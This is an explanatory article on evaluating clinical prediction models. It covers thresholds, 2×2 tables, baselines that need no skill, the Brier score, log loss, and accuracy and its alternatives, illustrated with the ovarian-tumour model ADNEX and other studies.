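# Evaluating probabilistic classifiers for clinical prediction: the Brier score, calibration, the area under the ROC curve, chance baselines and confidence intervals

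## What a probabilistic classifier produces and what an evaluation needs

A probabilistic classifier is a statistical or machine-learning model that takes information about a patient, such as age, blood results and features of a scan, and returns an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the patient has a given condition. The medical literature mostly calls it a "clinical prediction model" or "risk model". The condition is called the event, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the share of patients in a data set who have it is the prevalence, written π. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, cite more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for covid-19. Very few models reach routine practice, partly because of a lack of proper evaluation in representative patients.

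ADNEX (Assessment of Different Neoplasias in the adnexa), a model for ovarian tumours, is one of the better-studied exceptions. The adnexa are the ovaries, the fallopian tubes and the tissue around them. A woman with a malignant mass does best in a specialised cancer centre, while a benign mass may need only limited surgery or none, so doctors want to know which it is before operating. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model combines six ultrasound measurements with the patient's age, the type of hospital and, in one of its two versions, the blood marker CA125. The model returns probabilities for five types of tumour, one benign and four malignant, and the sum of the four is the probability of malignancy. Its developers fitted it to data from 5,909 patients at 24 centres in 10 countries. Several national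 guidelines now include it, and some manufacturers have begun building it into their ultrasound machines.

### From a probability to a decision

A predicted probability of 30% means that among 100 women who receive that figure, about 30 should turn out to have cancer. A surgeon still has to choose one operation or the other for each woman. The decision threshold, t, converts the probability into that choice. Patients whose predicted probability is t or higher count as high risk and get the intervention; the rest count as low risk and do not.

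The conversion discards information. When t is 10%, women with predicted risks of 11% and 99% fall into the same group, and if both tumours prove benign, the two errors count the same, as Barreñada and colleagues point out. A woman at 9% gets the opposite label from the woman at 11%, although their risks are practically the same. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) therefore prefer the probability itself when doctor and patient have time to talk. Their example is a couple with fertility problems, who can use a personal estimate of their chance of pregnancy even if the model separates couples only moderately well. In emergency medicine, where staff must act at once, risk groups tied to a recommended action are more practical.

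### Where the threshold comes from

Any threshold leaves two kinds of error. A false negative is a woman with cancer who gets conservative surgery, and a false positive is a woman with a benign tumour who gets the extensive operation. How bad each error is, relative to the other, fixes the threshold. Suppose a patient's probability of cancer is p, and extensive surgery brings a benefit B if the tumour is malignant and a harm C if it is benign. The expected gain from operating extensively is pB − (1 − p)C, which is zero when the odds p/(1 − p) equal C/B. That break-even probability is the threshold:

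t/(1 − t) = C/B, or equivalently t = C/(C + B).

Clinical guidance often recommends a 10% threshold for ADNEX. At t = 0.10 the odds are 1 to 9, so anyone who uses this threshold accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive, and values finding a cancer nine times as highly as avoiding a needless operation. This ratio applies to patients exactly at the threshold. Among all patients above the threshold, the ratio is normally much lower, because many of them have probabilities far higher than 10%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5%, or 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, or three false positives for every two true positives.

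Wynants and colleagues do the same calculation, measuring harm as the estimated percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness. This is 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for a needless operation and 0 for a benign tumour correctly left alone. The benefit of finding a cancer is then 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. They do not present this threshold as universal. Reliable estimates of harm are scarce, and a false positive does more harm where waiting lists are long, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it. The formula also gives the right cut-off only if the model's predicted probabilities are accurate.

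Many published studies omit this reasoning and use the threshold that classifies the most patients in their data correctly. That choice treats the two errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. In the ADNEX data that Wynants and colleagues analysed, this method gave a threshold of 31%, at which the model missed 12 of every 100 cancers. At a threshold of 6%, it missed 2. The chosen threshold is also unstable, because another sample from the same population could easily give a different one.

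### The 2×2 table

Once a threshold is in place, every patient falls into one of four cells. The figures below come from a study that Landolfo, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models*, carried out on women awaiting surgery for an adnexal tumour at five oncology centres and one other hospital, in four countries, between 2015 and 2019. Histology, the examination of the removed tissue, settled which tumours were malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, a prevalence of 48.5%. Van Calster and colleagues later reused the data set to illustrate performance measures, and at t = 0.10 they obtained these counts:

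| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (probability 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Low risk (probability below 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event who count as high risk, 414/434 or 95.4%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event who count as low risk, 296/460 or 64.3%. Both divide by column totals in the table, so they depend on grouping patients by their true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. The predictive values divide by row totals, which group patients by predicted risk, and the doctor does know that. The positive predictive value is the share of high-risk patients who have the event, 414/578 or 71.6%, and the negative predictive value is the share of low-risk patients who do not,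 296/316 or 93.7%.

Accuracy is the share of patients classified correctly, which here is (414 + 296)/894 = 710/894, or 79.4%. It gives a missed cancer and a needless operation the same weight. The 10% threshold, however, implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless operation, and with that weighting the 20 missed cancers (20 × 9 = 180) outweigh the 164 false positives.

All five quantities depend on t, and for that reason Wynants and colleagues insist that a model has no single sensitivity. Their own ADNEX data, in which 41% of the tumours were malignant, show the trade:

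| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% | 97% |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 76% | 94% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

The predictive values also depend on prevalence. Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)*, tested ADNEX at the same 10% threshold in women seen at UK hospitals because of symptoms and abnormal test results. Of the 617 women with an ADNEX result in the main analysis, 46 (7.5%) had ovarian cancer. ADNEX classified 41 of those 46 women as high-risk, along with 142 of the 571 others. Its sensitivity was therefore 89.1% and its specificity 75.1%, both fairly close to the surgical series, but its positive predictive value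 was 41/183, or 22.4%. Most of the fall from 71.6% is due to the lower prevalence, because a test with the sensitivity and specificity of the surgical series would have a positive predictive value of about 18% where 7.5% of women have cancer. The comparison is imperfect because Sundar and colleagues studied only premenopausal women and counted only primary invasive cancers as events. They nevertheless recommend ADNEX at 10% for triage in these hospitals. It produces about 3.5 false positives per true positive, well below the nine that the threshold allows.

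### Which patients supply the score

None of the 894 women contributed to the fitting of ADNEX. This matters because a model usually scores better on its training data, the patients its developers used to build it, than on anyone else. Fitting adjusts the model until its predictions lie close to those patients' outcomes. Some of the patterns it fits will recur in other patients, but the rest are coincidences that will not, such as the three oldest men in the sample happening to recover. Statisticians call the fitting of coincidences overfitting, and the resulting excess in the score optimism.

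Collins and colleagues measured the excess using CRASH-2, a clinical trial with 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They drew repeated samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients and fitted a model to each, predicting death from four clinical predictors and ten columns of noise. They scored each model by its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients who died above those who survived. An AUC of 0.5 means the model cannot separate the two groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A model built on all the patients reached 0.815. In the small samples, models scored on their own training patients had AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1, and the average was much too high. The excess shrank as the samples grew and was negligible in the largest.

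Developers can remove the optimism with a held-out test set, a group of patients they set aside at the start and don't use to fit or tune the model. But if a team has 200 patients and holds out 60, it must build the model on 140, which makes the model worse, and test it on 60, which makes the score noisy. In the CRASH-2 samples of this size, the held-out AUC varied widely and tended to fall below 0.815. Collins and colleagues advise against random splitting for most studies, partly because a team unhappy with its result can split the data again until it gets a better one. They make an exception for models such as deep neural networks, which may take too long to refit many times, provided that both parts of the data are very large.

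Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. The analyst divides the patients into k groups, usually 5 or 10, fits a model to all groups but one, scores it on the group left out, and repeats this for each group. Every patient then has a prediction from a model that did not train on that patient. The analyst has to repeat every step of model building in each round, including the choice of predictors, or the score will again be too optimistic. The analyst then discards the k models, fits the final model to all the patients, and uses the average of the k scores to estimate its performance. In bootstrapping, a related method, the analyst estimates the optimism by refitting the model to random resamples of the patients, then subtracts it from the training score.

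These are all forms of internal validation, because the test patients come from the same source as the training patients. In external validation, researchers apply the finished model to patients from another place, period or setting. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) connects internal validation with reproducibility and overfitting, and external validation with whether a model transports to new patients and benefits them. The developers of ADNEX recruited their patients between 1999 and 2012, so the 894 women from 2015 to 2019 provide an external test. Barreñada and colleagues found 47 external validation studies of the model, covering 17,007 tumours, but judged 91% of the validations to be at high risk of bias, often because the sample was small or nobody had checked calibration. Even good results in many studies would not establish that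 the model will perform well at the next hospital, since performance varies with the patients and the care they receive, which is why Collins and colleagues dislike the phrase "validated model".

### The questions an evaluation asks

In their review *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues sort 32 performance measures into five domains, each addressing a different question.

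- Ranking, or discrimination: do patients with the event get higher probabilities than patients without it?
- Calibration: among patients given a probability of 20%, do about 20% have the event? (For the 894 women, ADNEX's probabilities ran too low on average.)
- Overall closeness: how far do the probabilities lie from the outcomes, 0 or 1, that the patients turned out to have?
- Classification: at a given threshold, how many patients fall on the correct side?
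- Usefulness for decisions: would patients fare better if doctors followed the model than if they treated everyone or no one, a comparison usually made with net benefit, which sets true positives against weighted false positives?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another, and the last is the hardest to answer from a data set alone. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a recent model that predicts death in hospital among neurocritical care patients. Its calibration was acceptable, and its estimated net benefit was higher than that of treating everyone or no one. Yet nearly 70% of the patients above its threshold survived to leave hospital. The net benefit calculation did not include the harm that may result if doctors wrongly expect a patient to die and give up too early. The researchers warn against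 using the threshold as a reason to limit treatment.

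## Working out what a predictor without skill would score

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill, so the prevalence π is 0.05. A doctor who declares every patient healthy without examining anyone is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%. The doctor's rule is a no-skill predictor because it ignores everything about the individual patient. A model must beat its score, called the baseline. Baselines of this kind depend only on the prevalence, so an evaluator can calculate them before looking at the model's results. This is safer because someone who already knows the model's score may be tempted to pick a baseline the model beats.

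Four no-skill predictors cover most needs:

- The majority rule gives every patient the more common label, here "healthy".
- The fair coin calls each patient ill with probability 1/2.
- Proportional guessing calls each patient ill at random with probability π, which comes to about 50 of the 1,000.
- The prevalence prediction states the probability π, here 5%, for everyone.

The Python library scikit-learn offers all four as settings of one tool, documented under *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*. Two of the settings, "most_frequent" and "prior", assign the same labels and so have the same accuracy. However, "most_frequent" returns a probability of 0 or 1 for each class, while "prior" returns each class's share as its probability.

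### Expected accuracy

A single formula covers the first three rules. Suppose a rule calls each patient ill with probability θ, whatever the patient is like. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) uses the toss of a biased coin as its example of such a classifier. An ill patient then gets the right label with probability θ and a healthy patient with probability 1 − θ, so the expected accuracy is

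θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π).

The fair coin has θ = 1/2, so the expression equals 1/2 at any prevalence. Proportional guessing has θ = π, which gives π² + (1 − π)². Calling everyone healthy (θ = 0) gives 1 − π, and calling everyone ill (θ = 1) gives π. The majority rule gives the larger of these two values, max(π, 1 − π).

In the clinic, the coin correctly labels an average of 25 of the 50 ill patients and 475 of the 950 healthy ones, for an accuracy of 50%. Proportional guessing correctly labels an average of 2.5 ill patients and 902.5 healthy ones, for an accuracy of 90.5%. The majority rule is 95% accurate. It scores highest because the formula is linear in θ, so accuracy reaches its maximum at one end of θ's range. The three rules tie, at 50%, only when exactly half the patients are ill.

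With more than two possible diagnoses, the expected accuracy of proportional guessing is the sum of the squared class shares. *Classifying ecosystems with metaproperties from terrestrial laser scanner data*, an ecology paper, calls this sum the "accuracy by chance".

### Brier score and log loss

To judge the probabilities themselves, an evaluator needs a different measure. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and lower is better. If every patient receives the same prediction c, each ill patient contributes (1 − c)² and each healthy patient c². The average is

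π(1 − c)² + (1 − π)c² = c² − 2πc + π = π(1 − π) + (c − π)².

*On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the middle expression for a single patient, with the patient's true risk in place of π. The last form is the most useful for baselines because its first term depends only on the prevalence and its second penalizes a prediction that differs from the prevalence. The best constant prediction is therefore π, which scores π(1 − π).

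Predicting 5% for everyone in the clinic scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Predicting zero adds 0.05² to that, for a total of 0.05. Predicting one half adds 0.45² to 0.0475 instead, for a total of 0.25. It scores 0.25 at every prevalence, because each prediction is 0.5 away from the outcome. A model with a Brier score of 0.05 would look excellent compared with 0.25, but it does slightly worse than predicting 5% for everyone.

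The baseline π(1 − π) shrinks as the event becomes rarer, from 0.25 at a prevalence of 0.50 to 0.09 at 0.10 and 0.0099 at 0.01. The preprint by Van Calster and colleagues mistakenly gives 0.09 for a prevalence of 0.01. Using that figure as the baseline would make almost any model for a disease that rare appear highly skilled.

Log loss, the other common measure, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Stating the prevalence for everyone scores

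−π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π),

which in the clinic is 0.05 × 2.996 + 0.95 × 0.051 = 0.199. Stating one half scores ln 2, or 0.693. As with the Brier score, no constant does better than π. Log loss is much harsher on false certainty, however. Someone who gives all 1,000 patients a probability of zero has ruled out something that then happens 50 times, and the score is infinite. Software usually replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, so the printed value depends on the number its programmers chose.

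| Predictor | Probability stated | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0 for everyone | 95% | 0.05 | infinite |
| Fair coin | one half for everyone, label by toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| Proportional guessing | 1 for a random 5%, 0 for the rest | 90.5% | 0.095 | infinite |
| Prevalence prediction | 0.05 for everyone | 95% at any threshold above 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |

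When every stated probability is 0 or 1, the Brier score equals the share of wrong labels, so the 0.095 for proportional guessing is the share of labels it would get wrong. Choosing between 0 and 1 by coin toss would score 0.5 on average, twice the 0.25 scored by giving every patient a probability of 0.5.

### Why 50% is usually the wrong baseline

A doctor who knew nothing about a patient would guess the more common diagnosis. In the clinic, this majority rule is 95% accurate, so an accuracy of 80% is 15 points worse than a predictor without skill would achieve. People often take "chance" to mean 50% because there are two possible answers, and 80% is far above that baseline.

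The two ADNEX data sets show how much the baseline can vary for the same model. Among the 894 women awaiting surgery, 460 had benign tumours, so calling every tumour benign is right 51.5% of the time, and the prevalence prediction has a Brier score of 0.250. In the UK hospitals, where 46 of 617 women had ovarian cancer, the corresponding figures are 92.5% and 0.069. A baseline accuracy of 50% is about right for the surgical patients only because nearly half of them had cancer.

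Some researchers make their groups equal in size so that a classifier without skill would score 50%. In *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers to Psychiatric Imaging Data*, Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016) classified brain scans from 77 people with autism and 77 without, leaving out other participants to balance the groups. They warn that when one group is nine times as large as the other, high accuracy may mean only that the classifier picks the larger group by default. Balancing the groups solves this problem within the study, but does not show how the classifier would compare with always predicting the larger group in a clinic where far fewer than half the patients are autistic.

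Which baseline to use depends on the question. Comparing a model's accuracy with that of the majority rule, and its Brier score or log loss with that of the prevalence prediction, shows whether the model improves on knowing only the prevalence. The formula with θ gives the accuracy a model would get by luck, given how many patients it flags. If it flags 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients, θ = 0.10 and the expected accuracy is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 86%. The kappa statistic is calculated from a figure of this kind, while balanced accuracy, F1, the AUC and net benefit have their own baselines. Comparing a model with a fair coin shows only whether it does better than random guessing, and few people running a clinic need to know that.

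*Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) tests a model that uses first-person photographs of the places where people eat to predict their answers, on a five-point scale, to six questions about changing their diet. It reports both a random baseline and a majority baseline. On one question the model's accuracy was 30.0%, against 22.5% for random answers and 39.3% for always giving the most common answer. On another it was 23.3%, against 19.1% and 27.2%. If the paper had reported only the random baseline, the model would have appeared to succeed on all six questions, but it beat the majority baseline on only four.

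### When the prevalence comes from other patients

So far the no-skill predictor has used the exact prevalence among the patients it is scored on. In practice the prevalence usually has to come from the training data, as it does in scikit-learn's tool, and it may be different in the test data. Suppose 5% of the training patients were ill but 10% of the test patients are. With c = 0.05 and π = 0.10, the Brier score is 0.09 + 0.05² = 0.0925, compared with 0.09 when using the test prevalence. Log loss rises from 0.325 to 0.346.

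The gap is small, but it can matter in a close case: a model that scores 0.091 on these patients does better than 0.0925 but worse than 0.09. Both comparisons are legitimate. A doctor who had only past records would have scored 0.0925, whereas scoring 0.09 requires knowing a prevalence that nobody could know until the outcomes were in. Published work usually uses the stricter baseline, 0.09, because the scaled Brier score, which expresses a model's improvement as a fraction, divides by the score of predicting the observed prevalence.

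Larger shifts in prevalence make the training baseline far too easy to beat. Predicting 48.5%, the prevalence among the ADNEX surgical patients, for every woman in the UK hospitals would give a Brier score of 0.069 + 0.411² = 0.238. Predicting 7.5% for everyone instead would cut that by more than two thirds without distinguishing between patients at all. When the prevalence has moved this much, an evaluator should report both baselines, so that readers can tell whether the model is identifying ill patients or only estimating the prevalence better.

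The majority rule has a similar weakness when the prevalence is near one half. If 45% of training patients are ill and 55% of test patients are, the rule learned in training classifies everyone as healthy and scores 45%, although classifying everyone as ill would have scored 55%.

### The comparison a clinician would ask for

A doctor knows at least a patient's age and sex. Suppose that 400 of the clinic's patients are over 60 and 40 of them are ill, while 10 of the 600 younger patients are ill. Predicting 10% for the older group and 1.7% for the younger lowers the Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.0458 and log loss from 0.199 to 0.181. Accuracy at a threshold of 50% stays at 95%, because both predictions are well below the threshold. A new test with a Brier score of 0.046 would beat every no-skill predictor but would do no better than these predictions based on age alone.

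In a real evaluation, the analyst fits the simple model to the same training patients as the complex one and scores both on the same test patients. Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, ask for comparisons with uninformed guessing, a standard statistical model, and whatever method doctors currently prefer. They call choosing a poor competitor "weak comparator" bias. In one of their examples, Google researchers used deep learning on hospital records to predict deaths, readmissions and length of stay. In the appendix, the researchers compared it with logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, and found that deep learning raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 on each task.

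The choice of baseline can change how good a classifier looks, as a 2011 contest shows. The organisers of the ADHD-200 Global Competition gave 21 teams brain scans and personal data from 776 participants and asked them to classify 197 others as healthy or as having one of two subtypes of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Johns Hopkins Team Wins 'ADHD-200 Global Competition' to Develop Imaging-Based Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2011), the organisers' announcement from the Child Mind Institute, puts the accuracy of randomly assigned diagnoses at 33% or 38.75%, depending on the approach. All teams but one did better than that. Their average was 49.5%, and the best entry based on scans, from Johns Hopkins University, reached 60.5%.

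Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012), a competing team at the University of Alberta, preferred the majority rule as their baseline. In *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, they calculated that calling everyone healthy would have been right 55.0% of the time. The average entry scored below this baseline. So did the fourth-placed team, whose accuracy was 54.87% according to a member who commented on a blog post by Yarkoni (2011), *brain-based prediction of ADHD*. The Johns Hopkins entry scored above it, but it too labelled most participants healthy, correctly identifying 94% of the healthy participants and only 21% of the ADHD cases.

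The 55.0% is an estimate, because the organisers did not release the diagnoses of 26 test participants. If all 26 were healthy, the majority rule would have scored about 61%, slightly above the Johns Hopkins entry. If none were, it would have scored about 48%, slightly below the average team.

The Alberta team also supplied the stronger baseline. After trying many methods based on the scans, the team submitted a logistic regression that used only age, sex, handedness, IQ scores and the site that had collected the data. Its accuracy was 62.5%, the highest in the contest, partly because sex is associated with diagnosis. In the training data that Brown and colleagues analysed, 52% of healthy participants were male, compared with 82% of those with the combined subtype of ADHD. This also casts doubt on what the other models had learned, since a classifier may detect brain differences related to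 sex or age rather than ADHD. The commenter from the fourth-placed team recalled finding the idea "preposterous" when a colleague suggested using personal data alone.

Sometimes the relevant baseline is a measurement that clinicians already have, rather than chance. The hypotension prediction index is a commercial algorithm that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low during surgery. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025), a review, cites a pooled AUC of 0.89 for predictions 5 to 15 minutes ahead, which is very good against the no-skill value of 0.5. It also cites a study of 100 patients in which the index had a rank correlation of 0.99 with current blood pressure, which the monitor already displays.

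Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, therefore compared the index with a plain blood-pressure alarm in 91 patients, who had 448 episodes of low pressure (mean pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute). An instant alert from the index had a positive predictive value of 31% and came 2.4 minutes before the episode on average. For an alarm set at 72 mmHg, the figures were 27% and 2.2 minutes. Both missed about 1% of episodes. The index's pop-up alert, which appears only after 40 seconds of high readings, had a higher positive predictive value of 56%, but most of the difference disappeared when the plain alarm also had to persist for 40 seconds. Rellum and colleagues leave the question of whether the two are equivalent for patients to clinical trials.

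When a model follows the same people over time, the obvious baseline is a prediction from each person's own history. Someone whose mood was low last week will probably report a low mood this week, and a model can look accurate just by learning who tends to be unhappy. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed studies of algorithms that monitor mental wellbeing and found that about 77% used comparisons that ignored the patient's baseline state. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning applied to mobile health studies* (2024) used seven data sets from health apps to test easily computed baselines, such as repeating a user's last answer or averaging that user's past answers. These sometimes matched or beat untuned machine-learning models.

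## Reading accuracy when one class dominates

Suppose the clinic now has a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It classifies 40 of the 50 ill patients as high risk and misses 10. Of the 950 healthy patients, it classifies 855 as low risk and 95 as high risk. It is therefore right about 895 of the 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 89.5%. A rule that calls everyone healthy has a higher accuracy, 95%, but identifies none of the ill patients. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) calls the high score of such a rule the "accuracy paradox".

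### How specificity takes over

Ill patients make up a share π of the total, and the model labels a fraction of them correctly that equals its sensitivity. Healthy patients make up the remaining 1 − π, and there the fraction is the specificity. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, therefore write

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

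In the clinic, accuracy is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.040 + 0.855 = 0.895, or 89.5%. The ill patients contribute 4 of those 89.5 percentage points and could contribute at most 5. With the same sensitivity and specificity, accuracy would be 85% if half the patients were ill and 89.9% if 1% were. As the disease becomes rarer, accuracy approaches the specificity, 90%.

By the same formula, one percentage point of specificity adds as much accuracy as (1 − π)/π points of sensitivity, which is 19 points in the clinic and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. If a developer changes the model so that specificity rises to 92% but sensitivity falls to 50%, the new version misses 25 ill patients instead of 10, yet its accuracy rises to 89.9% because it produces 19 fewer false positives.

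Compared with calling everyone healthy, a model gains one correct label for each true positive and loses one for each false positive. It is more accurate only if true positives outnumber false positives, which means a positive predictive value above 50%. Many useful tests don't meet this condition, including ADNEX in the UK hospitals, where its accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 92.5% for calling everyone healthy.

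Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, consider accuracy meaningful only if the two types of error are equally serious, the prevalence is stable and the people affected agree on the trade-off. They think these conditions rarely hold. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At the two general conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers, and more than half of the papers used it. At the health conference, the AUC was more common.

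### Four replacements for accuracy

Researchers who distrust accuracy on unbalanced data usually use balanced accuracy, Cohen's kappa, the Matthews correlation or F1, which are all calculated from the same 2×2 table.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the clinic's model, it is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85. A rule that flags a share θ of patients at random has a sensitivity of θ and a specificity of 1 − θ, so it scores 0.5 whatever the prevalence. The majority rule also scores 0.5, which removes the paradox. Some researchers prefer the Youden index, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which contains the same information but sets no skill at 0. The clinic's model has a Youden index of 0.70. Chicco and colleagues explain the index with students who copy some of the correct answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. The index equals the fraction of answers they copied,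 however many of the correct answers are "yes".

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, so each patient in the smaller class counts for more. In the clinic, where there are 19 healthy patients for each ill one, missing one ill patient lowers balanced accuracy as much as 19 false positives do. For ADNEX, the ratio is 1.1 in the surgical data and 12.4 in the UK hospitals, although a missed cancer is not eleven times worse in one place than in the other. Balanced accuracy can also be high when nearly all the positive results are false. Chicco and colleagues describe a test with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97, but only about 2% of the people it flags are ill.

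**Cohen's kappa** measures how far accuracy exceeds the accuracy that a random rule would reach by flagging the same number of patients. The model flags 135 of the 1,000, so the random rule would be right 0.135 × 0.05 + 0.865 × 0.95 = 82.85% of the time. Kappa divides the model's gain over this figure by the largest possible gain:

(0.895 − 0.8285)/(1 − 0.8285) = 0.39.

Any no-skill rule, including the majority rule, has a kappa of 0 on average. But kappa depends on the prevalence. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would have a kappa of 0.70 if half the patients were ill.

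**The Matthews correlation**, often abbreviated to MCC, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of zeros and ones, one for the true diagnoses and one for the model's labels. According to *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, the biochemist B. W. Matthews introduced it to assess predictions of protein structure, and it is identical to the older phi coefficient. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the four cells of the table, it is

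(TP × TN − FP × FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

which comes to 33,250/74,477 = 0.45 in the clinic. It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average. For the majority rule the formula gives 0/0, but Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, show that 0 is the sensible value there as well.

Chicco and colleagues also derive a formula relating the Matthews correlation to the prevalence, π. If β is the share of patients the model flags, the correlation equals the Youden index multiplied by √[π(1 − π)/(β(1 − β))]. The clinic's model flags 13.5% of patients when only 5% are ill, so the multiplier is 0.64, and a Youden index of 0.70 becomes a Matthews correlation of 0.45. A classifier can have a low correlation without being close to guessing. For the rare disease above, the correlation is only 0.14, although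 a positive result makes illness 19 times as likely as before the test.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of the positive predictive value and the sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call precision and recall. It simplifies to 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), here 80/185 = 0.43. Calling everyone healthy scores 0. Calling everyone ill has a sensitivity of 1 and a positive predictive value of π, so it scores

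2π/(1 + π),

or 0.095 in the clinic. This is the best that a no-skill rule can expect, and it rises steeply with prevalence. Among the women awaiting surgery it is 0.65, so ADNEX's F1 of 0.82 in that group is less impressive than it looks.

True negatives do not appear in the formula for F1. If the clinic saw 9,000 more healthy patients and the model classified them all correctly, its specificity would rise from 90% to 99%, but F1 would stay at 0.43. This omission matters in medicine, where a true negative is often someone who avoids an operation or a biopsy. F1 also depends on which class the analyst calls the event. If the task were to identify healthy patients, F1 for the same 1,000 labels would be 0.94.

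### The disagreement over the Matthews correlation

Chicco and Jurman recommend the Matthews correlation over accuracy and F1 whenever a threshold is available, mainly because it is high only if sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values are all high. A high F1 guarantees only high sensitivity and positive predictive value, and balanced accuracy can be high even when a predictive value is very low, as in the rare disease example. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they also propose it as the standard measure in place of the AUC. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) also describes the Matthews correlation as particularly informative, and F1 as especially useful for imbalanced data.

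Chicco and Jurman support their case with six invented tables. In one, 91 of 100 patients are ill, and the classifier finds 90 of them but mislabels all nine healthy people. Accuracy is 90% and F1 is 0.95, while the Matthews correlation is −0.03. In another, half the patients are ill, and the classifier calls nearly everyone ill. F1 is 0.66 and the correlation is 0.07. The correlation is the clearer warning in both tables, but a reader who compared accuracy and F1 with their no-skill values would also have seen that neither classifier was any good. Calling everyone ill would have given an accuracy of 91% and an F1 of 0.953 in the first table, and an F1 of 0.667 in the second.

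In their real example, Chicco and Jurman trained five classifiers to recognise colon cancer from gene activity in 62 people, 40 of whom had the disease. The Matthews correlation ranked gradient boosting first, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 69%. Accuracy and F1 both ranked k-nearest neighbours first, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 52%. Chicco and Jurman regard this low specificity as a flaw that accuracy and F1 don't reveal. But in a group with this mix of patients, k-nearest neighbours would produce about four extra false positives for every three extra cancers it found. Many doctors would accept that exchange, and the Matthews correlation doesn't account for that preference. Although Chicco and Jurman repeated the experiment ten times, each test set held only about 12 people, so the ranking is also uncertain.

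*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* rejects accuracy and all four of its replacements as measures for models that support medical decisions, mainly because they are improper at most clinical thresholds. A measure is proper if, on average, no other set of probabilities can score better than the true ones. If a patient's true risk is 20% and the clinic's threshold is 10%, a model that reports 20% classifies the patient as high risk and is right one time in five. A model that wrongly reports 5% classifies the patient as low risk and is right four times in five, so accuracy is higher for the wrong probability.

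Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 2,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 patients each, in which they knew every patient's true probability. About 30% of patients had the event, and the threshold was 10%. They compared the true probabilities with several distorted versions. One of these was so low overall that the event occurred 2.3 times as often as predicted, and its Brier score was no better than that of predicting the prevalence for everyone. At the 10% threshold, it nevertheless beat the true probabilities on every measure discussed here:

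| Measure | True probabilities | Distorted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.8% | 70.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.567 | 0.675 |
| Kappa | 0.088 | 0.336 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.190 | 0.338 |
| F1 | 0.500 | 0.551 |

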